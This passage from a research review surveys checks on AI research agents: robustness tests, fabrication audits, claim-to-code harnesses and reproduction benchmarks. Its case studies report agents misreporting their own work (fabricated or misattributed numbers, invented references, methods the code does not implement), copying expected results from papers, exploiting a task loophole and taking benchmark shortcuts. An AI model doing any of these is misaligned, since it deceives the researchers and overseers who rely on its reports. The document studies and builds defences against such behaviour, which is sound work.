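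Gao and Xiao developed this into a systematic test. One agent lists the reasonable choices for a published study, another rejects invalid ones before seeing any results, and a program runs the remaining combinations. For ten published papers, this produced 1,755 estimates and cost $28 to $96 per paper. An analysis supported the published conclusion if its effect was statistically significant and in the same direction. The share that did so ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one outcome in another. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, which tells readers to examine the choice of definition.

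These percentages count every valid combination equally, although some analyses are better than others, and they omit any choice that no agent proposed, so they are not the probability that a conclusion is true. All 150 agents in the trading study fitted the same kind of trend line, which their instructions may have encouraged, while 58% of the human teams had used a different approach. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 counted volume in shares. A test that used only those agents would have missed most of the disagreement about volume, so a robustness test should include models from several companies.

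The agents must also work separately. In trial runs without isolation, some found and copied other agents' work. When Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on the reports, the spread of estimates hardly changed. When they showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the agents in some groups agreed much more, but largely through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

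## Checking written claims against code and logs

A result can hold up across many runs and still be misreported in the paper, and reviewers who read only the paper rarely notice. Hui Chen and colleagues compared FabScore's findings with AI reviews of 38 Agents4Science submissions in which FabScore had detected fabrications. The AI reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims, or about 14%.

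The reviews flagged about half of the claims based on data other than those described in the paper, and about a third of the misreported results. They flagged only a tenth of the claims where the code followed a different procedure, which made up most of the total. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63% cited a contradiction within the paper and only 4% cited a mismatch with the code. A paper built on hardcoded numbers can be entirely consistent, and then even careful reading won't expose the problem.

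Some newer AI reviewers therefore run the code. The one described in *FactReview* (2026) does so to test a paper's empirical claims. Hui Chen and colleagues also cite *The Story Is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research (the study of how neural networks work internally) by running its code.

### Four types of claim

Meng and colleagues divide the claims in a research paper into four types, each of which needs different evidence.

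| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Smith et al. showed X" | The cited work exists and supports the statement |
| Number | "Achieves 87.3%" | A recorded output of the experiment described |
| Method | "We use a three-layer network" | Code that does this |
| Conclusion | "Outperforms the baseline by 5%" | The numbers and methods it rests on, and reasoning that someone can check |

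Citations are the easiest claims to check automatically, because a program can look up each title in academic databases. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes such a check of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the check flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as invented. The checking system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of those may be real. A lookup also doesn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

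Conclusions are the hardest to check because correct numbers can accompany an unsupported explanation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5, while helping to write a paper, presented accurate tables from the result files and made three unsupported claims about the paper's structure in the same exchange. The model's tone did not indicate which statements were reliable.

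### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues tested papers from five research systems, including their own, ScientistOne. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers on each of five optimisation tasks. The audit made four checks:

1. **Score.** A language model extracts the main score from the paper. The auditors then re-run the submitted code with the official evaluator and compare the two.
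2. **Specification.** Five LLM judges inspect the code for specification violations, and the majority decides.
3. **References.** A program looks up each bibliography entry in four academic databases, and a language model examines near matches.
4. **Method.** LLM judges compare the paper's method section with the code. They accept simplifications and object only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

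People confirmed every problem found by the first three checks and a sample of the verdicts from the fourth. None of the checks covers conclusions.

| System | Scores that matched | Papers with a specification violation | References not found | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
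| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(The score check leaves out the task whose score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so the auditors ran each one five times. A reported score matches if it differs from the re-run average by no more than 1% of that average or three standard deviations, whichever is larger. For example, if the re-runs average 100, the limit is 1% when the standard deviation is 0.2 and 6% when it is 2.

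One paper by AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a program that assigns language models to GPUs, but the submitted code scored 22.79 when re-run. The difference of 2.60 is 11.4% of the re-run score. It would fall within the limit of three standard deviations only if the re-runs had a standard deviation of about 0.87 or more. The auditors traced 25.39 to an ablation experiment that tested a different version of the program. The system's writing model receives summaries from every stage of the experiments and took the score from the wrong one.

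Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven mismatches come from the same mistake. Meng and colleagues call it cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the generated paper reported a lower score than its code achieved, on a task where higher is better. That case, at least, looks more like a mix-up than an attempt to pick the best result.

A paper can report a nearly correct score but describe a method that its code doesn't use. In a paper on scheduling database transactions, AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 3,311, while the re-runs averaged 3,214, a difference just outside the limit. The paper attributed the score to an algorithm called STAR, which evaluates each schedule with an estimate that takes little compute instead of simulating it. But the code ran the full simulator every time and contained none of STAR's main features. Only three of AutoResearchClaw's 15 papers matched their code, probably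 because its writing agent works from information about the experiments without seeing how the program works.

The systems that failed the reference check most often, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, wrote references from the model's memory. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 retrieved theirs from databases and had no failures. AutoResearchClaw failed three times, each time because it listed the same real paper under an informal title taken from a file supplied with the software.

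Meng and colleagues wrote the standard, built the winning system and ran the audit, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Their adaptation of the other four systems worked worst for AI Scientist-v2, which is designed to train machine-learning models. Its instructions encouraged it to try many settings within one program, so it called the evaluator from its own code in ten papers. Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons of specification violations and methods.

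ScientistOne's perfect record on specification violations also depends on how the judges voted. One task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. Three systems independently found the same loophole, moving values into the wrong columns. A majority of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's version, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. If a majority had flagged all three versions, each system would have received one violation. The auditors didn't measure how many problems their checks missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher for every system.

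### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The 25.39 was a real measurement, so a program searching the output files for it would have found it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) investigated how common such errors are in papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent scientific papers. An LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

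Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 of these papers by hand and found the right source for 158. Forty-seven of the other 53 matched a value that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no match. After correction for how the team had chosen the sample, misattributed numbers made up about 81% of the unsupported results. In one case, a standard deviation was reported as an average error. In another, a paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method.

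A few of these matches may be coincidences. One paper reported that its circuits needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The reported ratio may have had no real source, so 47 could be slightly too high.

Searching the agent's files for each number accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results, because the files can contain thousands of values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker with two further tests, neither of which uses a language model. The first compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. The second repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys, and accepts the paper's number only if it fits better than all of them.

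For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker found 0.87487 in a file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and no decoy, such as 0.8747 or 0.8751, matched equally well. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. This number appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker rejected the result because the best match was a training setting.

The checker accepted 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) had the right source. It caught misattributed numbers mainly by comparing words, while the decoy test helped it catch numbers that were wrong. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered real numbers, the checker accepted 18.9% of them without the decoy test and 1.3% with it.

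This precision comes with lower coverage. The checker would accept only about 23% of a typical set of results, and between 57% and 72% of the results it didn't accept had a valid source. A result that fails the test therefore needs a closer look, but failing is not evidence of misconduct.

Checking only the main results can also be misleading about the whole paper. The benchmark's judge found problems in only 14% of its checks on whether Claude Opus 5.5's numbers had a source, but it made just two or three such checks per paper. The fixed-rule checker examined every number and could accept only 14% of them. The agent may report its headline results more carefully than its other numbers, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis until someone labels more of the agent's claims by hand.

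### EviBound checks that the promised files exist

Harnesses can also check claims before a paper is finished. The simplest of three published designs is EviBound, in which the agent must state in advance what evidence a task will leave behind:

1. The agent writes a contract listing the run's identifier, the files it will produce and the measurements it will record, with an acceptable range for each.
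2. An approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract.
3. The code runs and saves its outputs in MLflow, a program for tracking experiments.
4. A verification gate asks MLflow whether the run exists and finished, and whether all the promised files are there. If the contract requires it, the gate also checks that the measurements fall within their ranges.
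5. A task that fails can go back for up to two more attempts at the faulty stage. Only tasks that pass both gates reach the report.

Ruiying Chen tested this on eight short computing tasks. Without gates, an agent prompted to criticise its own work reported success on all eight tasks but left no verifiable evidence. Chen reports two false claims with the verification gate alone and none with both gates. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

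The case for two gates is weaker than these figures suggest. Chen writes that the verification gate had blocked both false claims, so neither would have reached the report. The approval gate would have saved the time spent running those tasks. Chen also ran each system only once per task, and the number of tasks verified by the system with one gate is five in one table and six in another.

The gates do little to check the numbers in a report. Chen gives the example of a report that gives accuracy as 94.3% when the metrics file contains 76.2%. The verification gate compares the file with the range in the contract, not with the sentence in the report. If the contract allows anything from 70% to 100%, the run passes and the false sentence remains. The gate also can't detect a faulty calculation if its result was saved correctly.

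### ScientistOne records the source of each claim

ScientistOne links claims to evidence while it writes, so an auditor doesn't have to search for the source afterwards:

1. The writing agent drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag. The tag points to a log line, a score, a reference or the result of an ablation.
2. A program checks that each tagged item exists and that the main score comes from the selected run.
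3. A language model looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair baselines. The writing agent then corrects or removes the faulty claims, and the second and third steps repeat until the outline stops improving.
4. The agent turns the outline into a paper, one section at a time.
5. A claim verifier compares the finished sentences with their sources, because rewording can introduce new errors. The draft becomes final only when no serious violation remains.

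The second step would have prevented the 25.39 error, because an ablation's score would not have matched the selected program's score.

Meng and colleagues found 639 sentences with numbers in ScientistOne's 15 papers and compared each with the log line in its tag. The numbers agreed in 627 cases (98.1%). Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and two to four were real errors. However, the comparison allows a difference of up to 5%, so a claim of 26.2 would match a logged 25.0, which is too loose for results that differ by 1% or 2%.

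The tags worked less well for claims about methods. A ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the submitted code was an ordinary routing program that never called a language model. The claim verifier had checked statements about methods against the experiment logs but did not flag this one.

### VeriLoop combines fixed rules with a second model

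*VeriLoop* describes a harness that checks the calculations as well as the files:

1. The agent registers each claim with its measure and dataset. The harness records a hash of the supporting log and withdraws its approval if the agent rewords the claim after adding the latest evidence.
2. A program searches the logs for the report's decimal numbers. It flags missing numbers, reversed signs and numbers that are absent from the log file the report cites.
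3. Another program reads the code without running it. It looks for results written directly into the code, random data in exception handlers and models chosen by their test scores.
4. A second model inspects the code, logs and report with a list of possible defects. It can't change any files, and it doesn't receive the working agent's summary.
5. The report passes only if both the fixed rules and the second model approve it.

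The developers tested the harness on 16 saved projects, seven with a defect and nine without. Each model reviewed every project three times, and the table gives the majority verdicts.

| Auditor | Defective projects blocked | Sound projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no model | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Codex | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
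| Fixed rules and Codex together | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

The fixed rules run in milliseconds and cost nothing, but they caught one of their five errors by accident. A report gave a total as 720.591 when the monthly figures added up to 720.587. The rules blocked the report because 28 other cells used different units from the log, and they still blocked it after the developers corrected the total.

The numbers were correct in both of the sound projects that the rules blocked. One project gave a confidence interval that the agent had calculated from logged counts but had not logged. The other described a logged value of −1.4598 as "1.4598 percentage points below". Codex approved both projects in every review. The developers therefore recommend blocking a report outright for problems in its code, but sending warnings about numbers to the second model.

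The denominator bug shows why tracing numbers isn't enough. A script split its data into segments and calculated the root-mean-square error of each, the square root of the total squared error divided by the number of points. It divided by the number of points in the whole dataset instead of the segment. If a segment contained a quarter of the data, its reported error would be half the true value. The program finished normally and the wrong values were in the log, so the fixed rules found nothing. Haiku and Codex caught the bug in every review, but Sonnet missed it in all six of its reviews, three with the agent's summary and three without.

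With only seven defective projects, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 65%. Five of the seven defects were planted, and every model caught all five, so only the two natural errors distinguish the models. The developers finalised the fixed rules after seeing the projects. They also changed the label of the project with the unlogged confidence interval from defective to sound. Under the original label, Codex would have caught seven of eight defective projects.

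A later test on 21 new tasks could measure only false alarms, because none of the 18 completed reports contained the defect its task was designed to provoke. The rules wrongly flagged two of 289 numbers. Their detection rate for new defects is still unknown.

### When a second model helps

VeriLoop's results don't show that the auditor has to be a different model from the one it audits. The agent that wrote the denominator bug ran on Haiku. Haiku found the bug when reviewing the files in a new session, but Sonnet, a different model from the same company, did not find it.

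*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the question on a larger scale. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude and several models from other companies then reviewed them. In the comparison below, Claude reviewed each item in a new session, and every reviewer saw only the item, not the original request.

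| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better, but GPT-5.4 alone also found more errors than Claude alone, 64 against 56. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work.

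Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 54 (94 × 86 ÷ 150), so some errors are evidently hard for both models. Song also cites an analysis of over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, so better reviewers may also overlap more in the errors they miss.

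Two reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models. On average, two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a Claude review and one by another company's model shared about 41%. Changing the model therefore makes a second review somewhat more independent, though not as much as using an unrelated expert might.

The type of work seems to matter too. Claude scored best on code and the other companies' models scored best on tutorials. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, and none of the items was a research paper. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords. It may have given Claude too little credit, because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean.

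A different model can also raise new false alarms. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often an objection that a real tool or feature did not exist. A model trained before a study's software was released could easily make this mistake.

A fixed-rule program and a language model check numbers better together than either does alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators and asked it to judge each result. It accepted 95% of the properly sourced results but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the fixed-rule checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. Of the 129 results not used to tune the checker, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those had the right source.

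The choice of judge can also change the overall verdict on a paper. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the benchmark's submissions, it passed twice as many on integrity as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had. The two judges ran in different harnesses, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. Four repeated gradings by the original judge agreed on 90% of individual criteria, but this shows only that it applied its own standard fairly consistently. Pass rates from different judges shouldn't be compared.

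### A complete record of the wrong experiment

FARS keeps the proposal, code, logs and results of every project, including failed ones, in a shared workspace. This makes its papers unusually easy to trace, and FabScore could verify nearly 98% of the claims it checked. Even so, one paper reported an effect of about 10 percentage points when the results file recorded 2.2.

Human reviewers found many more problems than FabScore did. Tang and colleagues collected 282 reviews of 140 of the 166 FARS papers. Two of the 53 named reviewers belonged to the team that built FARS, too few to affect the overall result much. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in more than a quarter of the papers, but they also often criticised narrow experiments and weak methods. Comparing a paper with its logs can't detect that an experiment was too narrow, because both describe the same experiment.

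ScientistOne's papers had a similar weakness. All 12 scores that the auditors checked were correct, but an AI reviewer accepted only six of the 15 papers and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 10. Across the five systems, the reviewer's most frequent complaints were that the papers left out comparisons with published methods and did not test their programs in a complete computer system. A harness can verify every number in such a paper without detecting the missing comparison.

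The FIRE-Bench agents that tested for racial bias made a more serious mistake by leaving racial clues in the clinical notes. If they had reported this procedure accurately, with real references and correctly logged numbers, their papers could have passed all the checks in EviBound, ScientistOne's audit and VeriLoop's fixed rules, even though the conclusion would have been unjustified.

FARS checks each plan against the proposal, but this check can also miss a flaw already in the proposal. To find the flaw in the bias study, a reviewer has to ask what else could have changed the predictions.

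## Re-running and rebuilding results independently

A paper can match its code and logs in every detail and still be wrong, because all three may contain the same mistake. An outsider who repeats the work may find the mistake, but the chance depends on how much of the original work they reuse.

### Running, repairing and rebuilding

The easiest test is to run the released code on the released data. If this produces the reported number, the number came from that code and doesn't depend on the original machine. The code may still contain a bug or a hardcoded score, which would give the same number on every run. If the result differs, the reported number may be wrong, or a library may have changed since publication. An agent that succeeds at this test has shown only that it can install software and follow instructions.

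Often the released code lacks a file or no longer runs, so the agent has to repair it first. If the new result then matches the published one, it also shows that the agent can work out what was missing, provided the repair did not change the method. In the RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues found that successful agents disclosed their changes to released code and showed that the measured computation was the same. If repaired code gives a different result, the repair may be the cause.

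The hardest test is to rebuild the experiment from the paper alone. Under the definitions given at the start, this tests replicability, although most of the studies below call it reproduction. A match is strong evidence for the result, because newly written code is unlikely to repeat a bug in the original. It also shows that the agent understood the method. A mismatch may mean that the original result is wrong, that the paper omits a decision, that the agent made an error, or that the results differ by chance.

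### What outsiders can inspect

These tests depend on what the original researchers released. Ding and colleagues checked what came with 24 runnable research systems. Twenty (83%) came with code, while nine (38%) came with seeds or execution traces. Only 38% had a documented method for checking that their ideas were new.

The sample is small and isn't random. Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidates, considered only public work and deliberately included five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry. When a second person coded the systems, the two coders agreed more often about what the developers had released than about autonomy, novelty checks or the selection of results, so the release figures are more reliable than the others.

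The survey includes a reporting checklist for reviewers, based on the evidence that Ding and colleagues looked for. This evidence includes the code, seeds and traces, the rule for choosing which results to report, the method for checking novelty, and the points where people intervened. For each disclosure, the checklist lists the failure it helps expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. For example, a selection rule lets a reader see whether the reported run was the only one or the best of fifty.

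Human researchers release code about as often as AI agents do, and it is usually incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an automated auditor to examine 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Eighty-seven papers had code, but there were only eight for which the auditor found the code behind every result it traced. Some of the missing code may exist in places the auditor didn't check.

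### From CORE-Bench to RECLAIM

CORE-Bench, introduced in 2024, covers the easier tests, in which the agent receives a published paper's code and data and answers questions about the results. At the hardest level, the agent gets no container or command for running the code. The best agent of 2024 solved 19% of the tasks at that level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent now solves 100% of the tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark.

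The corrections were necessary because strong agents had exposed faults that weaker ones never reached. Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the old tasks. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file the original researchers had left behind. Results still depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the new tasks in one harness and 51.3% in another.

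PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. An LLM judge awards marks using a detailed list of requirements that the papers' authors helped write. In early tests, the best agent earned 27% of the marks, and human experts earned 41% under comparable conditions. Incomplete replications can earn marks, so a score of 27% doesn't mean that the agent replicated about a quarter of the papers.

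RECLAIM compares papers with different amounts of released material. Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each of 100 papers from 2025. They picked the experiment that needed the fewest resources while supporting the paper's main claim, and fixed the target number and the tolerance. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% in classifying satellite images. An agent succeeds only if it gets a result within the tolerance from an experiment it ran itself.

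| What the original researchers released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent must also write the program | 15% |

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each run from its logs and outputs. A run scored zero if the agent copied the number from the paper or wrote it into the code. Three people also graded all 396 runs that started, without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82 (1 would mean no false successes and no missed successes).

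The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 planned runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 38 runs, the agent measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model. The original researchers are partly to blame for such confusion, because in seven papers the released settings differed from those in the text.

These rates probably understate what agents can do today. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini as research agents because of the cost, and ran each of their four models only once per paper. The difference between 41% and 27% could be due to chance. The drop when agents had to rebuild results without code is better supported. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, succeeded on 14 of 34 papers with everything released and four of 33 without code.

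### Matching a figure or a whole paper

A single target number doesn't suit every experiment, especially if the agent has to run a smaller version of it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, a set of 310 tasks, each based on a figure from one of 100 papers. The agent sees the paper with the figure removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to produce its own version of the figure.

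An LLM judge then compares the new figure with the original, reads the code and can run it. It scores five things from 0 to 1 and takes the average:

- how closely the figures match
- how well the new results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent followed the rules and acted honestly

An agent can therefore get a good score for a careful small experiment whose curve differs from the original. Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs GPT-5.5 to do the programming. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks like those it trained on, and on 60% of scientific tasks kept out of training.

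The judge that gave these scores also supplied the training signal, so Faraday may have learned to score well with this particular judge. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had scored it higher, which is some reassurance, but those cases can't show how often the judge favours Faraday wrongly. The gains on the held-out tasks were also modest, averaging 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

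In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) turned eight award-winning papers into research briefs and gave them to six research systems, which produced 45 manuscripts. AI reviewers accepted ten. Human experts then wrote three reviews of each accepted paper, and 59% of those reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Nobody repeated the experiments, so despite its name, *MLReplicate* doesn't test whether results can be reproduced. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

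### Reproducing social science

Social science is a useful second test because researchers often publish their data and analysis code, and others have already checked many of these packages by hand.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. The benchmark includes only results that were identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code solved 93.4% of the tasks and Codex solved 62.1%. Much of the difference came from old packages with missing libraries or file paths that worked only on the original computer. Claude Code repaired all of these, whereas Codex often produced no answer.

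Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the data and code. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents copied the expected numbers from the text. Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to favour analyses that agreed with the paper. Codex's accuracy fell further, to 60.0%, but Claude Code's was 70.0%, slightly higher than with the paper alone. Claude Code's errors therefore seem to have come from seeing the paper's results, with or without the added instruction.

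*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, tested whether an agent could reproduce published results without seeing them. The study used 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced. One model extracted a description of each paper's methods. The agent received this description, the data and the results tables with every number removed, and had to write the analysis from scratch. A program then compared each cell in the agent's tables with the original.

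The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, gave 91% of its regression coefficients the right sign. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Over 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. These figures leave out the 19% of coefficients for which it produced no number.

Kohler and colleagues used another model to trace the mismatches to their causes. Gaps or errors in the original papers were the most common cause, ahead of mistakes by the agent. In one study, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper didn't explain which number meant which party. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, but the correct number was 200. A better agent may guess correctly, so the number of mismatches attributed to the papers also depends on the agent.

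Both of these benchmarks reuse the original data, but *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to find new data, which is closer to what social scientists mean by replication. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the agent must register a plan before starting the analysis and is graded partly on whether it follows the plan. The studies include some that failed to replicate, so an agent that confirms every finding will do badly.

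These benchmarks lack a comparison with human teams. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (June 2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams.

| Type of team | Reproduction rate |
|---|---|
| People only | 94% |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% |
| ChatGPT with minimal human oversight | 37% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced about as many results as the human-only teams but found significantly fewer major coding errors. Relying on the assistant may have made people less thorough, but the published abstract doesn't establish why this happened. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

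Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers in which people working with a newer coding agent finished about twice as fast as people working alone. The experiment measured speed, so it doesn't contradict the finding about missed errors.

### Why these percentages can't be ranked

| Study | What the agent had | What the percentage counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
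| Nadgir and colleagues | Code and data known to work | Tasks solved | 100% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Code and data, nearly all known to give the result | Tasks solved | 93.4% |
| Kohler and colleagues | A description of the methods, and the data | Coefficients with the right sign | 91% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The paper and public data, no code | Papers whose main number matched | 15% |

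The table shows higher success rates for social science than for machine learning, but the studies define success very differently. Kohler and colleagues' 91% falls to 43% if a coefficient has to be within 2% of the original, and Claude Code's 93.4% falls to 78.0% if every task for a paper has to be correct. Part of the gap between the fields may still be real, since many machine-learning papers require the agent to train a large model, while a regression takes seconds.

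The choice of papers matters just as much. Three of these studies kept mainly results that people had already reproduced, whereas RECLAIM included papers without checking that their results were right. The studies also used different models and harnesses. Even within one benchmark, agents may score higher because they recognise the paper. Both agents scored 100% on CORE-Bench's social science papers, but when Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles and authors' names, the scores fell to 88.9% and 76.5%.

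### When the agent fails, who is at fault?

In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent carried out the method faithfully but got a number that differed from the published one by more than the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a subtle error, the result varied by chance or the published number was wrong, because no person repeated these experiments on the same computers. A mismatch can't be used to judge either the paper or the agent unless the other is already known to be reliable.

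The company SAI had AI agents try to reproduce 168 top papers from the 2026 ICML conference. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed 105 reproductions, and more than 80% of the paper's claims held up in only eight of them. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, also gives the number as eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Neither account mentions a test of SAI's agents on papers known to be sound, so the low rate doesn't show how many of the papers are bad.

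Some individual failures are much clearer. Four papers depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Another paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters were trained. Anyone can check that discrepancy without trusting the agent that found it.

Controls with known answers show how far to trust an agent's verdicts. Known-good controls are results that people have already reproduced, and known-bad controls are results the agent should reject. The table shows how much these controls matter, assuming for illustration that 20% of published results are flawed.

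| Known-good results the agent reproduces | Known-bad results it wrongly passes | Chance a result is flawed after the agent fails | Chance a result is flawed after the agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 62% | 9% |
| 40% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 23% | 0% |

If an agent reproduces only 15% of sound results, its failure raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to just 23%. A success by the same agent would still be convincing if it never passes bad results. The second row resembles Claude Code when it could see the published paper and answered more than a third of the impossible tasks.

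In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, so flaws in the papers can't explain most of the AI-led teams' failures.

Most of the work in these controls is establishing the right answers. At RECLAIM's average of $12.21 per run, testing an agent on 20 good and 20 bad results would cost about $490. Kohler and colleagues' agents cost between $0.93 and $7.54 per paper where the cost was recorded. But to establish the right answers, Alizadeh and colleagues had to run every package by hand three times, and Kohler and colleagues relied on reports from a large network of volunteers.

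Known-bad controls are easier to make, since removing a data file is enough. But missing data are easier to notice than a wrong formula, so a good set of controls also needs planted errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested automated checkers of policy research against a catalogue of errors. When each paper contained one error, the best model in early 2025 found about 30% of them, and the best model in July 2026 found 99%. They measured false alarms with an earlier model, so the 99% figure does not measure how many sound papers the newest checker would flag.

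Using several independent agents can also help. Under the assumptions above, if an agent that reproduces 40% of sound results fails to reproduce a result, there is a 29% chance that the result is flawed. If five such agents failed independently, the chance would rise to 76%, slightly higher than after a single failure by the 90% agent. In practice the gain is smaller, because agents tend to fail on the same difficult papers. Using agents built on different models is better than running the same agent five times.

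The largest trial of this approach was a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test ICML 2026 papers. The rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required participants to attempt a rebuild even when no code was available, to label small-scale tests as such, and to publish their scripts and logs. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports 6,816 attempts on 2,226 papers. Teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers, a disagreement that a single attempt on each would have missed.

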